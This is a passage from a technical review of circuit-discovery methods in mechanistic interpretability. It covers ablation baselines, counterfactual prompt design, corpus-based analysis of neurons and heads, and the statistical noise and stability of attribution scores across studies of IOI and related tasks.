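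The additional harm was large on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the trained constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as a random prompt's activation, 33% as much as the mean, and 89% as much as a counterfactual prompt with new random names. The trained constant's ranking of components by importance also agreed best with the ranking from counterfactual prompts, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros.

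This supports the use of matched counterfactual prompts, though it comes from one task and doesn't include Gaussian noise. Li and Janson point out, however, that researchers must devise a suitable change for each task and that some tasks may not have one. They add that a counterfactual that shares most of its words with the original can still give the model some of the deleted information.

### An average needs a data set

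When researchers replace an activation with its average over a set of prompts, the average keeps only what the prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the IOI templates but had three unrelated names. A name repeats in every ordinary IOI sentence, so an average over those would have kept the repetition. The average over three-name sentences removes it but keeps the fact that a head is outputting a name.

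The replacement method is part of the task, so Miller and colleagues advise using zeros if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean values if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name.

A reader of the blog post that accompanied the paper objected that an average over ordinary web text should remove the expectation of a name just as well as zeros do, so "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the data set is named. The reply on behalf of Miller and colleagues conceded that their wording was imprecise. The correction strengthens their argument, because averages over IOI sentences, three-name sentences and web text remove different information. Studies that use different averages are therefore different experiments, even if they all call the method "mean ablation".

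Replacing activations with a mean also affects the output differently from replacing them with activations from a single counterfactual prompt. Miller and colleagues give an example in which Pythia 2.8B had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean activations reduced accuracy to 33%, which is chance, while activations from another prompt reduced it to 0% because they favoured a wrong sport.

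### The 87% figure again

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues and varied the test that had given it 87%.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads outside it. This left extra connections in place, such as direct ones from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything except the specified connections, the score rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit therefore gave the right name a much larger advantage than the full model does.

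Using activations from individual three-name prompts instead of means lowered the score, as did replacing heads at every token position instead of only at positions outside the circuit. Averaging over more prompts raised it, and about four prompts per mean were enough to reproduce the 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that a mean over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names.

The published 87% also pools the two name orders. Prompts in BABA order consistently scored higher than prompts in ABBA order, so the figure depends partly on the proportion of each and may not describe either group.

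The order of averaging matters here too, as it does for faithfulness in general. If c is the circuit's logit difference on prompt i and m is the full model's, the two versions are:

$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which was substantially lower for their circuit than the average of ratios. The gap can be very large if the full model has almost no preference on some prompts, as in this invented example.

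| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 5,100% |
| Average | 2.51 | 2.51 | |

The ratio of averages is 100%, with more than 99% of the weight on the first prompt. The average of ratios is 2,590% because the second prompt's denominator is tiny. Neither figure shows that the circuit is off by exactly 1.00 on both prompts, in opposite directions.

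Miller and colleagues found something similar with the real sentences, where some IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent and the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. They consider the average of ratios the more natural measure, but outliers like these make it hard to interpret alone. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average. At a minimum, a paper should give its formula and show the spread across prompts.

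### Checking a pair before using it

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens under the tokeniser of the model being studied. Word count is a poor guide because a tokeniser may split one landmark's name into more pieces than another's. A pair that matches under one model's tokeniser may not match under another's. Zhang and Nanda chose their factual pairs by token count. Prompts of unequal length need another way of matching positions.

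The two prompts need the relevant words in the same positions, as well as equal length. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji prompts both end in "is in the city of", so the last token of each landmark has the same position and a researcher can patch one into the other. Two IOI sentences from different templates could have the same length while a verb in one lines up with a name in the other.

Ideally, the comparison prompt differs from the original in only one feature. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model has to pick the right content and connect it to a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates these steps with two counterfactuals, one that changes the correct letter and one that changes the correct content. By contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) pairs each arithmetic problem with a random one in the same format. This can show which components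 take part in the calculation, but it reveals little about what each one contributes because both numbers and the result change at once.

The change should also have a large effect on the output. Replacing the Colosseum with the Pantheon would leave the answer as Rome, so there would be no difference to recover. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoids this problem for logical expressions by changing a single element that switches the expression between true and false. In IOI, repeating the other name instead reverses the preference, while introducing a third name only removes the reason for it and should produce a smaller change. The model also has to be good at the counterfactual task, as Mueller and colleagues note, or the comparison run will contain its own errors. Researchers should publish their pairings with the prompts, as MIB does.

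The last check is a control pair in which nothing relevant changes. For IOI, the second prompt could replace "store" with "park". Patching between the two should barely affect the choice of name, so a head with a sizeable effect is probably reacting to the wording. Yamakoshi and colleagues used synonyms for this purpose in their Winograd sentences.

Researchers can also keep the same pair of prompts and patch other places as a control. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this for two models that write out their reasoning. Patching the selected tokens recovered at most 16% of the difference in output in one model and 19% in the other, but across the tests it recovered roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

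## Taking prompts from ordinary text instead of templates

A researcher can make a prompt from any passage of ordinary text by cutting it off at some token and treating the token that came next as the right answer. A single page yields hundreds of prompts this way, and nobody has to write a template or choose a task beforehand. Researchers sometimes use these prompts to test a circuit they found with a template. They can also start from ordinary text, either by observing one component across a large corpus or by using an algorithm to sort the model's predictions into tasks.

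### One neuron on four corpora

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run many sentences through the model and look for what the most activating ones share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treating each of the 768 numbers in its final vector for a sentence as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what a song means. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top ones described historical events and opened with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have reached a clear but mistaken interpretation of the neuron.

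Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for randomly chosen neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora (the fourth was another selection from Wikipedia).

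The annotators did just as well with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both saw a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. So a clear pattern among the top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar.

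Some findings did hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any single corpus and for 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend running such studies on several data sets. Their experiments don't alter activations, so they test what a neuron responds to, not how it affects the output. But circuit studies also label components, and a label based on one prompt set can be wrong in the same way.

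### A head that looked harmful

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a negative name mover, meaning that it lowers the logit of the right name on IOI sentences. It is hard to see why training would produce such a head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) found the explanation by studying the head on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already occurred, in this case "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, and the head lowers its logit in the same way. Suppressing copies always looks like a mistake in IOI, because the right answer is always a copied name, but in ordinary text it reduces the model's errors on average.

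McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample met their three criteria for copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on any prompt set. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten tokens that the head suppresses most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything except copy suppression. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. Then they computed:

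$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the change. For the numerator, the change leaves copy suppression in place, and for the denominator, it replaces the head's direct effect on the output with an average. The result was 76.9%, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most.

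This also changes the explanation of how the IOI circuit recovers when researchers disable its name movers. Wang and colleagues attributed the recovery to backup heads, but McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". They still can't predict exactly when the head they studied will suppress a token or how strongly, and they have no equally detailed explanation for larger models. They also still relied on the template, using IOI sentences to measure the recovery.

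### A line-width head that also attends within years

In a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, earlier researchers had identified an attention head in an early layer that attends from one newline to the previous one and helps the model track the length of the current line. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that displays a head's attention across a broad sample of text. They used it to find two other behaviors of this head.

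The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two pieces, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends from later to earlier pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Most of the examples examined fitted one of the three behaviours.

Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar activations inside the head, so the three behaviours might really be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's activations on the token pairs where its output was largest and reduced them to the few dimensions with the most variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things, but they treat this check as a source of hypotheses. Nobody has yet run the stricter test of splitting the head into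 three artificial heads and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

Luger and colleagues also examined a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, and selecting an answer is one case of this, though they say they lack a description precise enough to test.

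These cases need different corrections. The copy-suppressing head and probably the answer-selecting head each do one general thing, so the account from the narrow task is right but incomplete. The line-width head has other behaviours that can't be inferred from the narrow account, and prompts made only of wrapped lines could never reveal them.

### Sorting predictions by their gradients

Browsing a corpus still requires someone to pick a component and notice a pattern. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to find tasks automatically. Their method starts without a known task, unlike methods that cluster prompts within one.

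The procedure relies on gradients. A prediction's gradient measures how the model's error on that prediction would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, that the model predicts correctly and with confidence. Michaud and colleagues used 10,000 tokens, each with an error below 0.1 nats, which means that the model gave the right token a probability above 90%.
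2. Compute the gradient for each prediction with respect to all the model's parameters, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compare every pair of predictions by the angle between their gradients:

$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j)}{\pi}$$

4. Group the predictions with spectral clustering, an algorithm that puts items with high mutual similarity together.

Here ĝ is a scaled gradient. The similarity s is 1 for two gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. With 400 clusters, the average cluster contains 25 predictions.

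Most clusters contained predictions of just one token. Michaud and colleagues read these clusters and found that the token usually followed for a consistent reason. Some clusters were more abstract, such as one in which the model continued a numbered sequence, so the predicted tokens were different numbers.

They checked the clusters mainly by reading them by hand, and report only that many, though not all, were coherent. They also tested the clusters indirectly, using their theory that models learn skills in separate units whose frequencies follow a power law. From the way error falls with model size, they expected cluster sizes to decline with a slope of about -1.08. They measured -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory, but it can't show that any particular cluster is right.

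The method also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably unrealistic, and their own data are evidence against it, since the error on most tokens improved at several model sizes. The method also takes a lot of computation, and they applied it only to the smallest of the Pythia models they studied, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, and only to predictions that this model found easy. The clusters are collections of prompts, not circuits, so they don't explain how the model makes the predictions.

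### A circuit for each cluster

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) clustered contexts from the Pile by Pythia-70M's activations, gradients or both. They then searched for a circuit for each cluster and found thousands of circuits.

These circuits are made of features instead of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and each item is a feature. People generally find features easier to interpret than neurons. The rewriting is imperfect, so the circuits also include error terms for the part of the activation that the sum leaves out.

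For a template task with matched pairs, Marks and colleagues could patch in each feature's value from the other prompt. Contexts in a cluster have no matched prompt, so the team instead estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the probability of the token that actually came next. They added up these effects over all positions in a context, averaged the totals over the cluster, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. Setting a feature to zero probably disrupts the model less than setting a whole head to zero, because most features are already at zero on any given token. It is still much less specific than changing one name in an IOI sentence.

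The circuits showed that some clusters were less uniform than they looked. In cluster 382, the model predicts the next item in a numbered series. Some features in the circuit handle succession in general, while others recognise a narrow pattern, such as "A3" followed later by another "A", and copy information from the 3 so that the model can predict 4. In cluster 475, the next word is "to". One feature promotes it after words that can take an infinitive, while another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition. Both clusters therefore combine at least two mechanisms, and each cluster's average score describes them together.

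Marks and colleagues note that the method rediscovered features for succession and for copying repeated sequences, which earlier researchers had studied in attention heads using hand-made data. This is encouraging but covers only behaviours that were already known. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on template sentences about subject–verb agreement, such as "The athlete that the managers like", but call evaluating the clusters and their circuits an open problem. The automatic pipeline is published and runs, but its circuits have not been confirmed in the way that a tested template circuit has.

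### Sentences that do not line up

Ordinary sentences don't align token by token as template prompts do. Adding up scores over positions avoids this problem, but *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) shows that it loses information. The scores below are invented.

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | -8 | 0 | 1 |
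| B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Connection A has large effects at two positions, but its scores cancel. C ranks first although it has no large effect at any position. Both errors occur in practice. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues compared the top 1% of connections with and without cancellation and found that 17.1% differed. Only 3.9% differed between rankings computed in the same way from different subsets of the prompts. For the error illustrated by C, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

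Their solution is a data-set schema, a list of roles that occur in the same order in every prompt. Each role covers a span of one or more tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one span. The table shows their hand-made schema for IOI applied to two sentences of different lengths.

| Role | Shorter sentence | Longer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | While |
| Indirect object | Mary | Crystal |
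| Link | and | and |
| Subject | John | Jason |
| Next word | went | were |
| Rest of first clause | to the store, | commuting to the hospital, |
| Repeated subject | John | Jason |
| Action | gave a drink | gave a kiss |
| Last word | to | to |

Researchers first score the connections between individual tokens, including those through which a head moves information from one position to another. Then they pool the scores by role:

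$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here e is a connection between two roles, such as a particular head's link from "subject" to "repeated subject". D is the set of prompts, f_x(e) is the set of token-level connections in prompt x that belong to e, and g_x gives the score of each token-level connection. The circuit is built from the pooled scores. To test it on a prompt, the researchers translate each role back into that prompt's tokens.

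Writing and applying a schema by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it from samples of the prompts. In one version they also marked the tokens that most affected the studied model's output, so that those could get their own spans. In the best of three runs for each setting, at least 92% of the prompts were validly divided into spans, and the labels agreed with a human's for 82% to 100% of the spans. In the worst run, only 48% of the divisions were valid.

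They tested the circuits on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B by counting how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's. Circuits that distinguish positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore them. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each connection at every position. The schemas made with marked tokens did about as well as human ones, and sometimes better. On the greater-than task, the schema from the unaided language model did worse than these two at small circuit sizes. It put all four digits of the start year in one span, whereas the other two split the year into two halves.

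However, all the test prompts came from templates: IOI, greater-than, and a set of sentences about gender bias in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. The fixed order that a schema requires is already a problem for IOI. Haklay and colleagues had to treat its two name orders as separate data sets because the subject and the indirect object change places. Putting both names in a single span would have avoided this, but it would have mixed the two signals. If one schema can't handle two versions of the same template without such a compromise, it won't handle arbitrary newspaper sentences. For now, schemas extend circuit methods to looser templates more than to ordinary text.

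### What ordinary text costs

A matched counterfactual is hard to find for ordinary text, so researchers usually use zeros or averages instead. They can also edit the passage by hand, as Luger and colleagues did with a text about a trip to Zambia. In that text, a head in Haiku had an attention of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The attention fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the median for the other African countries they tried was 0.27. This edit is as good as a template contrast, but they could make it only because they already suspected that the head responds to a place that doesn't fit with the others.

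That suspicion came from 185 controlled sentences that Luger and colleagues had written in the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with one foreign city in each. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. In the corpus, the pattern was unclear even after they knew what to look for. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned only places from the same region. Earlier layers can also attach information about Zambia to a word like "a", so the reader can't always tell from the text what the head is responding to.

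Ordinary text also requires the model to do many computations at once. The probability of the next word depends on grammar, topic and stored facts, and the score used by Marks and colleagues includes everything that raises that probability. A logit difference would cancel some of these contributions, but a random token from a corpus usually has no single wrong answer whose logit could be subtracted.

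Choosing a corpus is also a way of choosing prompts. The four collections used by Bolukbasi and colleagues were distinct enough that a simple classifier could use BERT's vectors to tell most of them apart. OpenWebText is a reasonable choice for GPT-2 because it is modeled on GPT-2's training data, but it would be a less obvious choice for a model trained mostly on code. A random sample also consists mostly of common kinds of text, so a researcher studying multiple-choice questions, or rare and dangerous requests, may find almost none.

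Researchers can avoid some of these limits by using both kinds of prompt on the same component. Luger and colleagues found from a broad sample of text that the line-width head attends within years, and the tokeniser suggested that it should do so for every year from 1000 to 1999. They then put years into a fixed sentence, one at a time. The head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the corpus examples nor the attribution scores had revealed.

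## How many prompts are enough, and how noisy the scores are

Researchers run the model on a limited number of prompts, whether built from templates or taken from ordinary text, and average the scores. The number of prompts differs widely between studies. *RelP* (2025), which presents a method for approximating patching, uses 300 sentences to find circuits for subject–verb agreement and 100 others to test them. Its comparison of scoring methods uses 100 IOI prompts, while Zhang and Nanda patched heads on 500. Whether these numbers are enough depends on how much the scores vary, how similar the prompts are, and what the researcher wants to claim.

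### An average score is an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem. Researchers want to know how much a connection matters on average over all the prompts that call for a task, but they can only measure a sample:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\left[s_e(x, x')\right] \qquad\qquad \hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_e(x_i, x'_i)$$

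Here s is the attribution score of connection e on prompt x with counterfactual x′, μ is the true average score, and μ̂ is the estimate of μ from N pairs of prompts. The standard error measures how much μ̂ typically varies between samples. For independent pairs, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

Méloux and colleagues measured the variation by patching every connection in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, for IOI and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. They also approximated the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies a gradient by the difference between a connection's original and counterfactual activations. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

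The signal-to-noise ratio for any one connection is low on a single prompt, but averaging over prompts raises it quickly. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough to tell an important connection from a useless one.

Choosing between two connections with similar scores is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their scores have true means of 0.050 and 0.045, each with a standard deviation of 0.025. A handful of prompts would show that both means are above zero. But if the scores vary independently, it takes about 193 prompts before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, so many probably have nearly tied scores around the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Small changes in the average scores can therefore change which connections are included.

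More prompts also don't correct an approximation that is wrong in the same direction each time; they only make the wrong estimate more precise. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives an example from IOI in GPT-2, where a head in layer 4 ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4.

### How much the circuits change

Méloux and colleagues then tested how much this variation affects the circuits. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections.

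They changed the prompts by bootstrapping the existing set, generating new data sets, and paraphrasing. For the bootstrap, they drew prompts at random from the existing set, with replacement, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The table shows the circuits' average overlap and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

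| Change to the prompts | Overlap | Circuit error | Overlap without agreement task | Circuit error without agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New data sets | 0.79 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

The last two columns are averages of the published results for individual models and tasks. They make the comparison fairer, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the sentences in the agreement task, where the Llama circuits had error rates of 74% or more. Without that task, circuit error is almost the same for new data sets as for paraphrases.

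The table is weak evidence for Méloux and colleagues' inference that circuits are more sensitive to which prompts are in the sample than to changes in wording. In theory, the average score should vary about as much between bootstrap samples as between new samples of the same size from the same source. Yet for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new data sets. Resampling alone can hardly explain such a gap, so the underlying data sets probably differed in size or content.

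The two Llama models generally had less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. On IOI, their bootstrap overlaps were 0.39 and 0.34, compared with 0.67 for GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small's circuit was the same every time. This result needs checking, because the reported divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's is exactly zero, even though their answers differ on 8% of prompts.

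Some of the instability comes from how small the circuits are. Swapping one connection in a six-connection circuit lowers its overlap with the original from 1 to 0.71. When Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this poor don't explain the task, and their instability is weak evidence of how much a good circuit would vary.

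The settings can matter more than the prompts. Two of these IOI circuits, found with different ways of scoring and averaging, had nine and six connections and shared only one. Both had an error rate of 69%. On greater-than, a circuit of 28 connections and one of 10 shared three, with errors of 19% and 20%. Using more prompts wouldn't necessarily make such circuits more similar, because the methods may be estimating different things.

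In another test, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. Four appeared in more than 80%, according to the ranked list, though a figure caption gives the number as seven. Three of the four start at an MLP layer, which fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that MLP layers do the main computation in this task. The Jaccard index gives every connection the same weight, so it can be low even when a few connections appear in most of the circuits.

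They also tried Gaussian noise in place of counterfactual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2, on a range from 0.01 to 5. This doesn't measure sampling error either, since changing the amplitude changes the comparison.

### Filtering connections by sign

A positive attribution score means that a connection helps the model give the right answer, and a negative score means that it hurts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, looked for connections whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. Over 10 samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They excluded connections whose average score was practically zero.

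These percentages are fairly reassuring. A connection whose true average is 1.5 standard errors from zero would get the wrong sign in about 7% of samples, so it would have roughly an even chance of changing sign at least once in 10 samples. Most connections seem to be farther from zero than that, but their ranks can still change even when their signs don't.

Nikankin and colleagues then used a bootstrap to remove uncertain connections. They computed the scores on 10 resampled prompt sets and kept a connection only if its confidence interval lay beyond a threshold on one side. The results depended on whether they summarized faithfulness with MIB's performance score (higher is better) or its distance score (lower is better).

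| Model and task | Performance without filter | Performance with filter | Distance without filter | Distance with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
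| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The performance score rose in all six cases, but the distance score got worse in four of them. The filter may have discarded many weak connections that together affect the output. When the filter was combined with a different way of assembling the circuit, the performance score on the public test prompts rose in four of the six cases.

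Their confidence interval is also too narrow. It runs from

$$\hat\mu_e - 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat\mu_e + 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

where τ is the number of bootstrap runs and σ is the standard deviation of the averages from those runs. But that standard deviation already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by the square root of τ makes the interval shrink whenever someone runs the computer for longer, without any new prompts. With 10 runs, what should be a 95% interval has a confidence level of about 46%. The filter therefore removed fewer uncertain connections than intended, and its results don't show what a correct 95% filter would do.

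*Certified Circuits* (2026) also uses repeated samples, but with a mathematical guarantee of stability. The method can run any circuit-finding algorithm on random subsamples of the data, and it leaves out unstable components. In tests on image models and GPT-2, *Certified Circuits* reports up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy. However, the model may still use components that the method leaves out as unstable.

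### Reducing the noise in the scores

Researchers can also improve the scoring method. A popular version of EAP, called EAP-IG, moves the input from the counterfactual to the original in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies this average by the total change in activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that particular step:

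$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here a is one number in the activation, g is the gradient of the output metric with respect to a, and K is the number of steps. A connection's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its activation.

In an example adapted from their proof, connection A's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 2/3, because the large middle step has no effect. CEAP gives 2/3, but EAP-IG gives 1.11. Connection B's activation rises by 1 in each step with a gradient of 1/3, and both methods correctly give 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect.

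To test stability, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, found a circuit for each sample, and compared the circuits. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. The circuits overlapped at least about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more, so part of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it without adding prompts. However, CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful. The test was also run separately for each template, so it doesn't cover variation between templates.

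### Noise in faithfulness

Wu and colleagues call the variation in faithfulness between individual prompts largely benign, but this claim does not cover how circuits change between samples. They measure how far faithfulness is from 1. For one agreement sentence, this distance was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit, even though they had found the circuits for that sentence alone.

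The main cause is division by a number close to zero, as with the outliers that Miller and colleagues found. On the prompts with the worst scores, the full model usually gave almost the same output for the original and the counterfactual prompt. Before division, the gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others.

Wu and colleagues also found that when a prompt has a strong effect on the output, the top connections contribute much more than usual, while the minor ones contribute only slightly more. They call this selective contribution scaling. On a prompt with a weak effect, the minor connections make up a larger share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size misses more of it.

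For these reasons, they recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, unlike Miller and colleagues. The drawback is that this gives little weight to prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. In a study of those prompts, a small discrepancy may matter because it can change the answer.

Averaging first doesn't help if the full model's average score is barely above the floor. Rai and colleagues estimated how much the same circuit's faithfulness can differ between two sets of 200 test prompts. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, so a three-point drop on a new prompt set is usually no evidence that the circuit has failed. For one variant of the task about objects in boxes, where the floor was almost as high as the full model's score, the difference was about 122 points.

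### Where the two studies disagree about rewording

Wu and colleagues agree with Méloux and colleagues that circuits change between samples of the same kind of prompt. Their explanations are compatible, since the real effect of a connection can vary between prompts while the approximation adds its own noise. The artefact Wu and colleagues found comes from dividing by the model's effect, so it doesn't account for the instability Méloux and colleagues measured with the Jaccard index and circuit error, which don't involve that division.

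Studies differ on how much rewording prompts changes the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, and 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. On IOI and greater-than, the circuits also differed visibly between templates.

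Much of the conflict comes from what each group compared. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole data set before building a circuit, which hides differences between prompts if each data set contains a similar mixture. Wu and colleagues built a circuit for each prompt, which kept these differences visible. They also got their clearest result on subject–verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues' circuits had 6,000 connections, about 20% of the total, and were still less faithful than they wanted.

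Wu and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the Méloux study, say that paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit dramatically. In the 2026 version, circuits overlapped more on average after paraphrasing than after either of the other two prompt changes.

The more serious disagreement is about what researchers should estimate. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how uncertain the circuit is. Wu and colleagues doubt that a task has a single circuit, because people can phrase it in countless ways. In one case, they ran a sentence through the circuit found for another agreement sentence, and the model's preference for the right verb form fell from 0.12 to -0.22. They also tried sparse models, which are trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping they would use one circuit for all templates. On a coding task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between templates' circuits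 was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "impossible" in its conference abstract, but says only that it "may be challenging" in the full paper's abstract. The evidence supports the weaker wording, since countless templates don't imply countless circuits. The 30 agreement templates, counting singular and plural versions separately, formed only two clear groups. To choose a sample size, it is enough to know that scores from the same template tend to be more alike than scores from different templates, whether or not the two groups' circuits also use different mechanisms.

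### Why more names add little

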